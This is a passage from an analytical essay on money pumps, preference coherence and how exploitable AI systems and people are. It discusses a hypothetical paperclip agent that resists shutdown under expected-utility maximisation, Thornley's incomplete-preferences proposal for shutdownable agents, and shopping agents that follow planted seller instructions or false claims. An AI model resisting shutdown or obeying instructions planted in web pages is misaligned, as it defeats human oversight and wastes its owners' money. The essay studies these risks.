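Bales rejects all three premises. The first fails because nobody has found a full money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1 per cent chance or a 0.01 per cent chance. The agent never accepts a sure loss, though its choices may look foolish. On completeness, Bales disagrees with Thornley and suspects that the money pump works if we only want to model the system's behaviour. The third premise fails because, as Shah and Ngo argued, any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales thinks we can repair it only by learning what preferences these systems are likely to have.

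The second premise is that people will work hard to make AI systems competent, will abandon the less capable ones, and will probably use AI to improve the rest. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should make it less exploitable. Bales accepts that the argument has some force but doubts that it shows the vulnerability will disappear.

He starts with company boards, which face strong commercial pressure to make good decisions. Suppose a board has three members with these rankings:

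| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a board. Alice and Carol prefer X to Y, Alice and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences form a cycle, although no member's do. Many boards vote this way nonetheless, so either the cycles rarely do much harm or voting has other advantages, though companies that suffered from such cycles might never have traced their losses to them. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms. More intelligent agents may draw finer distinctions, which gives them more opportunities to be inconsistent. He doesn't regard either point as decisive.

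He then argues that immunity to exploitation is worth less than it seems. To exploit a system's preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the right offers. If the system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone who has the mineral can exploit them. Perfectly consistent agents also lose money to people who lie to them, threaten them or know more about the stock market. A trader who can't exploit a system's preferences might instead sell it something that doesn't work.

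Immunity also has drawbacks. Engineers might save the system more money by spending the same effort on making it better at finance. Calculating expected utility exactly can also take an impossible amount of computing. If 100 yes-or-no facts matter to a decision, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to consider. A system can make the calculation manageable by approximating or by ignoring most of the differences between combinations, but it then loses some accuracy or detail.

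The last drawback Bales describes arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it builds a successor without the cycle, the successor will lack at least one of these preferences. For example, the successor might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C, so it would see this as paying for a worse outcome. As long as it cares about outcomes and not about who brings them about, it might reasonably prefer a successor with the same cyclic preferences.

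Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He still expects pressure for AI systems to behave more like unexploitable agents, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk. His view seems right for accidental losses, since makers can concentrate on the most common cases, but it is less reassuring about deliberate exploiters, who could search for any remaining flaws. Bales mentions that having a system's source code might make this search easier.

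### Makers who want to keep the gaps

Some makers might deliberately give a system preferences that, according to the coherence argument, it will lose. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make agents that let people shut them down, and he developed the plan further in 2025. The agent would have preferences between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between futures in which it runs for different lengths. Improving one of two futures of different lengths, however much, would not create a preference between them.

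Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can either let people shut it down, probably early, or spend some resources resisting, which makes an early shutdown less likely.

| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

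An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because it compares outcomes separately for each length of time it might run. Whether it is shut down early or late, resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip. Resisting otherwise changes only how long it is likely to run, which it has no preference about.

To train such an agent, Thornley would have it choose repeatedly between short and long runs, and reward it less each time it chose a length it had chosen before. It couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy would be to choose at random. He and his colleagues reported that this worked well on artificial agents much simpler than the systems that might one day resist shutdown.

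Even if money pumps don't lead the agent to fill in these gaps, Thornley admits it might have no reason to keep them either. Agents usually want to keep their preferences because, with different preferences, they would act in ways they now consider worse. But if an agent with a gap between two futures came to prefer one of them, it would only start choosing something it was already willing to choose. Thornley has suggested training agents to want to keep their current preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown, although he thinks people could watch for this and train against it.

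If the proposal works, AI developers would have a strong reason to preserve a departure from expected utility. They would also have to make sure that later training, perhaps for an unrelated purpose, didn't remove it.

### How consistent language models are

Researchers have begun to measure the consistency of preferences in language models such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and switched the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

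Researchers checked models' preferences for cycles by picking sets of three outcomes at random. If a model answered by tossing coins, a quarter of these sets would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had fewer cycles, and larger models also gave more decisive answers.

This is strikingly consistent for systems that nobody designed to rank such different outcomes. But 500 outcomes can be grouped into more than 20 million sets of three, and if even half of 1 per cent of those sets form cycles, a trader would have about 100,000 cycles to exploit. Forced choices also can't reveal a preferential gap, because a model that has one still has to answer "A" or "B".

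Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average value and some random variation around it. The chance of choosing one outcome over another depends on how far apart their averages are relative to the variation. If the model fits well, a single ranking with some noise explains the answers.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes this explanation. It tests models against a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the rule requires it to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated how often noise alone would make a model appear to break the rule, and compared this with the models' actual answers. Every combination of model and dataset broke the rule by more than noise could explain, at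 a significance level of 0.01, even after the researchers controlled for prompt wording, option order and option labels.

But a model can break this rule without having a cycle. If it chose A over C only 65 per cent of the time, it would break the rule but still usually prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The study also treats the rule as a consequence of any single ranking with noise, which isn't quite right. Suppose B is always worth 1 and C always 0, while A is worth 2 on average but varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 4. A then beats B about 60 per cent of the time, B always beats C, and A beats C only about 69 per cent of the time. This breaks the rule even though each outcome has a single average value. Mazeika's statistical model allows some outcomes to vary more than others. The results are therefore good evidence that the inconsistency isn't just sampling noise, but weaker evidence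 that a trader could profit from it.

If a language model does contain several competing preference rankings, it may resemble Bales's company board, whose members each have consistent preferences but vote inconsistently as a group. A larger model might then be more consistent because one ranking usually prevails, but still have cyclic preferences where the rankings are evenly matched.

Some shopping programs use a language model to estimate how much their user would pay for things. If the model estimates that someone would pay $50 for headphones and $30 for a speaker, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to exchange the speaker for the headphones. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers to questions like these. They studied the models' estimates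 of other people's preferences, so their finding doesn't contradict Mazeika's results. But a program that relied on such answers could waste its user's money as Assistant-Bot does, even if the language model had no preferences of its own.

None of these studies attributes any consistency it found to exploitation. Mazeika and colleagues link it to the models' size and ability. Larger models might be more consistent because they have learned simpler rules, because they imitate people's opinions more accurately, or because they understand the questions better. To find out whether exploitation plays a part, researchers could train two copies of the same model, let traders exploit only one during training, and compare how many cycles each has left.

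Makers can also train for particular preferences directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated models' attitudes to risk from their choices between options, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of nearly four between families of models. The researchers then trained an open-source model to follow a utility function they had chosen, at two levels of caution. In both cases, the model's choices between new sets of options closely matched the target level.

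## What adversaries actually extract from people and AI systems

Developers can correct the flaws they find in their own tests, but an adversary looks for the ones they missed. If nobody is trying to exploit an agent, chance largely determines how often it meets a losing series of offers, whether it goes through with them, and how much it loses. An exploiter can make the offers as often as he likes, word them so that the agent is likely to accept, and raise the stakes once he knows that it will.

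### Exploitable by whom

Suppose a shopping program has orderly preferences among 100 kinds of tea, except that three of the teas form a cycle. A trader who knew only that a cycle existed and checked sets of three at random would need to check about 80,000 of the 161,700 possible sets on average. A more skilful trader would ask the program to choose between every pair of teas, which takes 4,950 questions, and work out the cycle from the answers. A former employee with a copy of the program's preferences wouldn't need to ask anything. Someone who knew the cycle but couldn't get hold of the three teas would earn nothing from it.

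The program is always exploitable, but only some of these people can exploit it. The knowledge they need also depends on the flaw. The coffee drinker with circular tastes has only three cups to choose from, so a trader who knew nothing about her and kept offering one of the other two at random for a cent would still make a sale half the time.

Some writers on AI safety therefore call a system "agent-like with respect to you" if you can't pump resources out of it. A related argument is that if you can't see how to construct a Dutch book against a system, it is inexploitable with respect to you, and so at least as coherent as you are. The first conclusion seems right, and it may be all that matters to someone who hopes to profit from a much more capable system. The second doesn't follow, because you might fail to exploit the tea program just because you have no tea, and you would learn nothing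 from that about its preferences or yours.

An exploiter profits only from trades that the agent accepts, but agents can also lose out by refusing trades. In an example from a debate among AI safety researchers, two traders, Alice and Bob, can each veto any deal. One deal would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would take two mushrooms from Bob and give Alice three peppers. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Together, the deals would have left Bob where he started and given Alice two more peppers, one of which she could have given to Bob.

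Nobody can pump this pair, because each refuses any deal that makes him or her worse off, but each has missed out on a free pepper. One side in the debate concluded that markets and other groups are often hard to pump even though they don't behave like a single agent. The other side replied that sufficiently capable traders who wanted peppers would find a way to accept both deals. That may be true, but an adversary wouldn't help them find one, because he earns nothing from the deals they refuse.

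Searching for a flaw also costs money. If a trader spends $10,000 to find the cycle among the teas and earns three cents per trip around it, he would have to take a single household around more than 333,000 times to break even. But if a million households use the same program, he could earn $30,000 by taking each of them around once, unless rival exploiters got there first. All copies of a program share its flaws. People's tastes vary more, but people also share some inconsistencies, and psychologists have found one that is easy to turn into a money pump.

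### One student and 149 points

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments in which people choose between two bets and then put a price on each. One bet offers a high chance of a modest prize, and the other offers a low chance of a larger one. People often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971 and found it again in 1973 among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

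In an interview after one experiment, which Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted in a transcript, Lichtenstein questioned a student about these two bets:

| | If he wins | If he loses | Average result | His latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | −150 points | about 385 points | 550 points |
| Bet B | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | −100 points | about 386 points | 400 points |

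He had chosen B over A all three times. Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict and asked whether it bothered him. He said it was strange and perhaps showed that his reasoning wasn't so good, but that he had no qualms about it.

She then talked him through a money pump. He agreed that he should be willing to pay 550 points for Bet A. She offered him B in exchange for A, and he accepted because B was close to a sure thing. Then she offered him 401 points for B, and he accepted again, which left him 149 points down with no bet. He had noticed that he was losing before the loop was finished, and he asked how many times they would go through it.

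The demonstration made him less comfortable with his answers, but he found it hard to change any of them. Lichtenstein explained that he could escape by lowering his price for A to 399 points or less. He said this would only make him look rational, because he wouldn't really sell the bet for that. He also considered choosing A, but decided he would still be happier playing B.

He would probably have refused to go around the loop many more times, so a real trader who stuck to it might have taken 149 points from him before he quit. But a trader could have profited from this student without a loop, because his price for Bet B was a mistake regardless of his price for A. Bet B could pay at most 400 points, so if he had bought it at the price he named, he would have broken even if he won and lost 500 points if he didn't.

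### When experimenters kept the money

Other experimenters pumped real money out of their subjects. In an experiment published in 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien had people choose between the bets in each of six pairs and price all twelve. The experimenters warned their subjects that they might make any trade that fitted the subjects' answers, but didn't mention a money pump.

Suppose someone chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter would sell her the long shot for $5, exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. The experimenter did this once for every pair on which a participant's choice and prices conflicted, and the participant then answered all the questions again. Another group also answered twice, but without these trades. Braga gives the average number of conflicts per person and the average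 gap between the two prices. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of how much the average person would lose if the experimenter made these trades once for each conflict.

| | Conflicts per person | Average gap | Cost of one trip around each loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped group, first run | 2.42 | $3.27 | $7.91 |
| Pumped group, second run | 1.60 | $1.77 | $2.83 |
| Other group, first run | 1.89 | $4.79 | $9.05 |
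| Other group, second run | 1.68 | $3.41 | $5.73 |

The estimate for the pumped group's first run is more than the $7 each person started with, so it may be too high, but comparing the groups is still informative. The amount at risk fell by almost two-thirds in the group that had lost money to the pump, and by a little over a third in the other group. Experience with the bets apparently helped even the people who weren't exploited, and the pump seems to have added to the effect.

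These trades may have been unfair to some subjects, because the usual instructions asked only for a selling price, and someone who wouldn't sell a bet for less than $5 wouldn't necessarily pay $5 to buy it. The experimenters also tried a way of asking for prices that avoided this problem, and the results were much the same.

People lose much less money to the same kind of inconsistency when nobody pumps them. The economist Harrison analysed data from a similar experiment in which each person made 18 decisions and the experimenters picked one to count. He calculated that inconsistent answers cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents for the one that counted. Braga objects that the true cost could be several times higher, because Harrison could observe only the gap between people's answers, not how far each answer was from what the bet was worth to them. By the rough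 estimate in the table, one round of pumping cost people 44 cents for each of their 18 decisions, and the experimenters could have gone around each loop again.

In an experiment published in 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu asked 83 people to choose between two bets and state a fair price for each, then ran a money pump on anyone whose answers conflicted. They repeated this with the same pair of bets until the answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people gave conflicting answers, and they needed 1.7 rounds on average to learn to avoid the pump. Of these 29, only five gave conflicting answers on the second pair, and none did on the third.

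Some of the others made the mistake later. Of the 54 people who answered the first pair consistently, eleven gave conflicting answers to the second. By the third pair, the experimenters had pumped 40 people at least once, and only one of them gave conflicting answers, compared with six of the 43 who had never been pumped. The second group did worse even though everyone in it had already been consistent twice, which suggests that losing money taught people something that answering the questions didn't.

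It is less clear what this taught them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that the trades were compulsory. Subjects couldn't refuse a trade, as the student in the interview might have done, so they had to change their answers to protect themselves. No one in Chu and Chu's experiment ever played a bet, so a person could have avoided every loss by choosing one bet at random and naming a slightly higher price for it, without thinking about which she would rather play.

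### Prices or preferences

Pumping mainly changed the prices people named, rather than which bets they wanted, so it isn't good evidence that exploitation can make preferences consistent. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that people who had learned to be consistent under market-like discipline stayed consistent in other settings, even when the new choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They became consistent by lowering their stated values. According to Loomes and colleagues, people mostly lowered the price of the long shot.

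This fits an experiment published in 1990 by Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, who also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash. In 620 cases, someone had chosen the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and the cash sum fell between the two prices. Someone with circular preferences would choose the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot. Only 10 per cent of the cases followed this pattern. In 65.5 per cent, the person preferred the cash to both bets, despite having priced the long shot above it.

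Someone like this might price a long shot at $5 and then choose $4 over it. An exploiter can take her money if he can hold her to her stated price. If he had to let her choose between the long shot and $5, she would keep the $5, and he couldn't take her money this way. So most of the money lost in these experiments was probably lost because people overpriced long shots. The usual explanation is that, when naming a price, people start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it.

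Circular choices do occur, however. Before their 2007 paper, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had run several experiments in which people made choices but never named prices. In one example, a long shot paid £18 on tickets 1 to 30 out of 100, a safer bet paid £8 on tickets 1 to 60, and a third option paid a smaller sum for certain. Braga reports that 576 people produced 1,856 sets of three choices like these. In 13.9 per cent of the sets, people preferred the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to the certain sum, and the certain sum to the safer bet. Another 2.9 per cent showed the reverse cycle.

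Random slips would produce circular choices in either direction about equally often, so the difference suggests that some of these people really had circular preferences. But the experimenters didn't charge them for swapping, so we can't tell from the results how much a trader could have made. People also made more circular choices when a table lined up the results of both bets ticket by ticket than when each bet appeared on its own strip, so an exploiter who knew this would use the table.

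The way someone asks a question can matter even more than the layout. In a 1988 study, Tversky and colleagues described two road-safety programmes in Israel. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67 per cent preferred the more expensive programme. Other groups saw the same figures with one of the costs missing, and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent preferred the more expensive one. A contractor who hoped to build the more expensive programme would ask the public to choose, while an opponent would ask how much the extra lives were worth.

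Nobody in that study lost any money, and different people answered the two questions. But the results suggest that an adversary may not need to search for unusual people. He can ask ordinary people the question that produces the answer he wants and then hold them to it.

People may also correct inconsistent preferences without being pumped. In a 2007 experiment, Cherry and Shogren explained money pumps to their subjects using hypothetical examples. Loomes and colleagues report that this changed what people said in similar ways to real losses. So money pumps have some practical use as a diagnostic, even when nobody loses money. But the explanation came from experimenters who knew which inconsistency to look for, and few people have someone to point theirs out.

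People also put lower prices on low-probability gambles that weren't part of the pump, whether the pumping had been real or hypothetical. This was an improvement if they had been overpricing long shots, but any who enjoyed a small chance of a large prize may have become more cautious than they wanted to be. An experimenter can't tell which happened from the new prices alone.

### Adversaries outside the laboratory

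Loomes and colleagues doubt that results like Chu and Chu's apply much to everyday life. In the laboratory, people lose money within minutes of giving conflicting answers and can see exactly why. Outside it, those who openly run money pumps are mostly confidence tricksters. People protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by email, and these rules work without making their preferences more consistent.

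*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum discussion, lists several reasons why examples are hard to find. The conditions may be too specific for an exploiter to discover, or the gains on each transaction may be too small to justify the effort. The second explanation fits supermarket records, in which economists found that most inconsistencies were worth little. People may also recognise the trick and stop trading, as the student probably would have after another round or two.

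According to the same discussion, pumping might be common but hard to see, because people give up time, attention or affection and don't keep track of how much. For example, someone might spend every weekend going back and forth between two demanding friends and be no happier at the end of the year. This is possible but hard to test, because the person may enjoy the company or the variety and so get something for their time.

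Rules against dealing with strangers protect people less from firms they choose to deal with. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, found that many health club members who chose a flat monthly fee went so rarely that they would have paid less by buying passes for their visits. The clubs earned more from these members without having to identify them in advance. They only had to offer a contract that would appeal to people who overestimated how often they would exercise.

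This looks like exploitation, but it isn't clearly a money pump, because the same bill could have several explanations. A member might simply have overestimated how often she would go. Her preferences could then be consistent, and an accurate forecast would have saved her money. Or she might have preferred in January that she exercise in March, and then preferred in March to stay at home. That would be a reversal of preference over time, like that of the agent who pays for a lock and then pays to remove it. She might even have known about this tendency and chosen the monthly fee in the hope that free extra visits would get her out of the house.

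### Programs that face adversaries

A program that trades can lose money in even more ways. Suppose a shopping program starts the day with a pair of headphones and ends it with the same pair and $20 less. It might have exchanged the headphones for a speaker because a seller falsely claimed they were faulty, then paid to get them back when it learned the truth. It might have followed an instruction on a seller's web page to make the exchanges, as though its owner had written the instruction. Or the program might prefer the speaker to the headphones, a radio to the speaker, and the headphones to the radio, and have paid for each swap.

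Only the last of these is a money pump. An investigator could check for one by giving the program the correct facts, removing the planted instruction, and repeating the offers. If the program still went around the loop, circular preferences would be the likely cause. Making its preferences consistent wouldn't protect it from the other tricks.

A false judgement also led to the defeat of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than the best humans. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses. Human amateurs could beat this attacker, but it beat KataGo in nearly every game. The attacker led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the group was about to be captured until it was too late. People then learned the trick and won with it themselves.

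KataGo had become extremely strong by playing against itself, but this hadn't removed the weakness. Ordinary opponents rarely led it into such positions, so it lost few games because of them. Once someone searched for the weakness, the attacker could create those positions at will. Researchers later trained Go programs on the known attacks and tried a different kind of neural network. Some of these changes helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat the improved programs.

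KataGo's defeats show that a low rate of loss against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to how a program will do against an opponent that searches for weaknesses. They don't show that a capable program will have circular preferences, because KataGo always preferred winning to losing and its mistake was about which positions were winning. But the point about ordinary opponents applies to preferences too. If a shopping program has made a million purchases without going around a loop, its owner knows that loops are rare among the offers it usually gets, but not how hard it would be for someone to construct one.

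Trials with language models that buy and sell have also produced losses that don't depend on circular preferences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built the Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents bought goods and services for customers and others sold them. The buyers tended to take the first acceptable offer, and some of them fell for sellers' false claims or planted instructions. That year, Anthropic also let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold some of its stock at a loss.

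A bias towards the first offer is a kind of inconsistency, because the agent's choice between A and B depends on which comes first. A seller can exploit this by answering quickly and charging too much. But a money pump takes several trades, so it is difficult to use on an agent that stops dealing once it has accepted something. Such an agent could still lose a lot on its first purchase.

The shopkeeper's discounts are harder to classify. If Claude believed a discount would bring in more customers, it may have made a bad forecast. If it cared more about pleasing the customer than about profit, it may have got what it wanted at the shop's expense. Inconsistent preferences would be to blame if it gave a discount, then spent money or effort reversing it, and ended up worse off by its own standards.

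To exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences, a trader has to get the agent to accept several offers in the right order, whereas making a false claim takes one message. As long as agents believe such claims, someone who wants their owners' money has little reason to look for cycles.

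## Whether markets drive out exploitable traders

Traders can lose their wealth in a market even if nobody is looking for flaws in their preferences. In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive if they make profits, whether through reasoning or luck, and disappear if they make losses. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can therefore treat surviving firms as if they maximised profits. He and others applied the same idea to investors, arguing that those who decide badly lose money to those who decide well, until the better investors own nearly everything and set the prices. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

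If the hypothesis covered exploitable preferences, markets would select against them, making agents with such preferences poorer or rarer than other agents. Alchian's claim was more modest than Friedman's. He compares competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, *Market Competition and Selection*). Likewise, the market can't select a profit-maximising firm if there isn't one.

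### A small error, repeated

Suppose two traders start with $100 each and bet against each other on a fair coin. In every round, each stakes all his wealth, divided between heads and tails in proportion to his beliefs. The traders then split the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on the side that comes up. The first trader correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, and the second believes it is 0.6.

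| | First trader | Second trader | Second trader's wealth divided by first's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | $100.00 | $100.00 | 1 |
| After heads | $90.91 | $109.09 | 1.2 |
| After tails | $111.11 | $88.89 | 0.8 |

Heads always multiplies the second trader's relative wealth by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After one of each, his relative wealth is 0.96 times what it was. The average change in the logarithm of his relative wealth is 0.5 × ln 1.2 + 0.5 × ln 0.8, or about −0.0204 per round, so his relative wealth typically halves every 34 rounds.

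After 100 rounds, he still has about a 14 per cent chance of being ahead by luck, but after 1,000 rounds the chance is less than one in a thousand. His error costs him nothing if his rivals make bigger ones. Against someone who believed the chance of heads was 0.7, he would end up with nearly all the money.

The second trader loses his wealth because his beliefs about a coin are wrong, even though he is not exploitable. His probabilities add up to one, his preferences can satisfy all four axioms of expected utility, and nobody could make a Dutch book against him.

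### When selection becomes a theorem

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) prove theorems based on this mechanism. The theorems assume complete markets, in which traders can buy or sell a claim on any eventuality at any date. Roughly, if total output stays within bounds, all traders are equally patient, and some have correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs survive in the long run.

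The proof relies on traders selling whatever they would own in futures they consider impossible. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, for example, is also certain that 60 per cent of an endless series of tosses will be heads. In complete markets, he can and will sell everything he would own in a future with 50 per cent heads, in return for more in the futures he considers possible. If the coin is in fact fair, the future he sold is the one that happens, and he is left with nothing.

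The theorems also imply that Bayesians, who revise their beliefs by the standard rule of probability, outlast comparable non-Bayesians if they started out treating the truth as possible. This is the closest the theorems come to showing that markets favor coherence, because someone who revises beliefs by another rule can be open to a Dutch book. But the market also drives out some Bayesians. If two Bayesians treat the truth as possible, the one with fewer unknown quantities to estimate does better, because the other loses money while learning what the first already assumed.

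A trader who saves more can outlast one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose the first coin trader now spends 5 per cent of his wealth in each round and bets the rest, while the second spends only 2 per cent. Spending less multiplies the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's by 0.98/0.95 per round, which adds about 0.0311 to the logarithm of that ratio. His mistake about the coin subtracts only 0.0204. The ratio therefore doubles about every 65 rounds, and the first trader's share of the total wealth shrinks toward zero even though he was right about the coin.

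In the theorems, a trader's survival depends on an index that combines the trader's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Blume and Easley later showed that the conditions in these papers are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

### How inaccurate traders survive

Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a claim on every possible future of her career or her town. Blume and Easley found that the selection result can fail in such markets. Investors who are too optimistic about an asset may push its price so high that the best choice for investors with accurate beliefs is to spend more now and save less. The accurate investors' share of the wealth then shrinks toward zero because they save less.

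Even complete markets don't always drive out traders with mistaken beliefs. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that they do if total output is bounded, or if there is a limit to how strongly traders dislike gambling a given fraction of what they consume. If neither limit holds, traders may become so cautious as the economy grows that they bet little on their disagreements, and so lose little from their errors. In one of the paper's examples, two traders disagree more and more but end up consuming equal shares.

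*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) gave an earlier reason to doubt that markets drive out exploitable traders. Noise traders are investors who trade on mistaken beliefs, and those in the paper's model misjudge how much returns vary. Such investors may take more risk than they realise and earn higher average returns for it. In the model, they could come to own most of the wealth.

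The model assumes that the noise traders don't affect prices, which Blume and Easley consider a serious weakness. If mistaken investors came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed investors might profit by trading against them. The result therefore shows that a mistaken investor can get rich in a market too big for him to influence, but it is weaker evidence that mistaken investors as a group can come to own most of it.

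Irrational traders can also affect prices after they have lost nearly all their money, so their losses don't show that prices are what they would have been without them. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) describes an economy with a stock that pays an uncertain dividend and a bond that always pays 1. Without irrational traders, the stock is worth half a bond. Then an irrational trader with almost no wealth spends most of it on claims that pay only if the dividend is extremely low. Everyone else would have very little to live on in that case, so they value anything that would pay them then. The bond would still pay 1, while the stock would pay very little, so the stock's price falls to about a quarter of a bond.

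### Why nobody corrects the price

Arbitrage, in which well-informed traders bet against mispriced assets, may not fully correct prices. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) points out that these bets are risky because noise traders' opinions are unpredictable and may become even more mistaken before they improve.

Suppose a share worth $100 sells for $120. An arbitrageur borrows one, sells it, and plans to buy it back for $100. If enthusiasts first drive the price to $150 and the lender wants the share back, she loses $30 even though she was right about its value. If she manages a fund, her clients may see the loss and withdraw their money just when the bet has become more attractive. Knowing this, she may make only a small bet at the start, so the mispricing lasts.

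A money pump can make a profit even if prices never return to their proper level. Once the coffee drinker has paid for her third swap, the trader has her three cents and can stop trading. He bears a price risk only while holding cups between swaps. The limits on arbitrage help explain why people with mistaken beliefs about shares keep their money, but they protect someone with circular preferences less.

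### Wealth growth is not coherence

As the coin traders show, a market can ruin a coherent agent with false beliefs, but it can also ruin one whose beliefs are true. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of her wealth at even odds, and she wins 60 per cent of the time. If she wants only to maximise her expected money, she should stake everything each time, since every dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. She will then have money left after ten rounds only if she wins all ten, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. If she starts with $100, her expected wealth after ten rounds is about $619, all of which comes from that small chance of having $102,400.

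Her preferences satisfy all four axioms. She values each extra dollar as much as the last, so for her a small chance of a fortune makes up for almost certain ruin.

The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth, would have her stake 20 per cent each time. After 100 rounds with 60 wins and 40 losses, four gamblers who each started with $100 would have these amounts:

| Gambler | Share staked | Final wealth |
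|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds and is very cautious | 5% | $240 |
| Knows the odds and follows the Kelly rule | 20% | $749 |
| Follows the Kelly rule but thinks she wins 65% of the time | 30% | $437 |
| Knows the odds and maximises expected money | 100% | $0 |

The gambler with the false belief ends up richer than two of the three who know the odds. According to Sandroni, earlier work by Blume and Easley found a similar result in markets. If everyone saves at the same rate, anyone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth eventually owns everything. But if nobody does this, the most accurate forecasters don't necessarily become the richest. Blume and Easley add that traders whose rules aren't rational can drive out traders whose rules are.

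This seems to conflict with the later theorems, in which attitudes to risk don't affect survival. Those theorems apply to traders who choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and their usual assumptions rule out a gambler who risks everything. Kogan and colleagues, for example, assume that the value of a little extra consumption rises without limit as a trader's consumption approaches zero. Real agents, including programs told to maximise expected profit, need not have such preferences.

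Firms can fail for a similar reason. Dutta and Radner, whose work Blume and Easley describe, studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of cash in reserve, because its owners would rather have the rest now. Eventually, a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. A firm has the best chance of surviving if it keeps more cash than its owners would like.

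Suppose a third trader joins the coin market. She divides her wealth equally between heads and tails, but her preferences among coffees are circular, and a seller exploits them to take 1 per cent of her wealth each round. Relative to the wealth of an accurate trader whom nobody exploits, hers halves in about 69 rounds. The coherent trader who is wrong about the coin loses half of his in 34, so the market would ruin him first.

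Being pumped would eventually ruin a trader, so competition does select against it. The selection is stronger when she loses a larger share of her wealth. The coffee drinker who rarely met her three offers lost an average of 0.000075 cents per decision. If she started with $1,000 and kept losing the same fraction of her wealth, she would need more than 900 million decisions to lose half of it. Saving slightly more would easily make up for that loss.

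### Traders who break the axioms

An agent can break the axioms of expected utility without having circular preferences. For example, many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it can violate the independence axiom.

Suppose a cautious coin trader thinks the chance of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and judges every plan by the least favourable chance in that range. Like the other two, he values money by its logarithm, so doubling his wealth is equally good however much he has. If the market as a whole is worth the same after heads as after tails, he divides his money so that he gets the same amount either way, and he loses nothing to the accurate trader.

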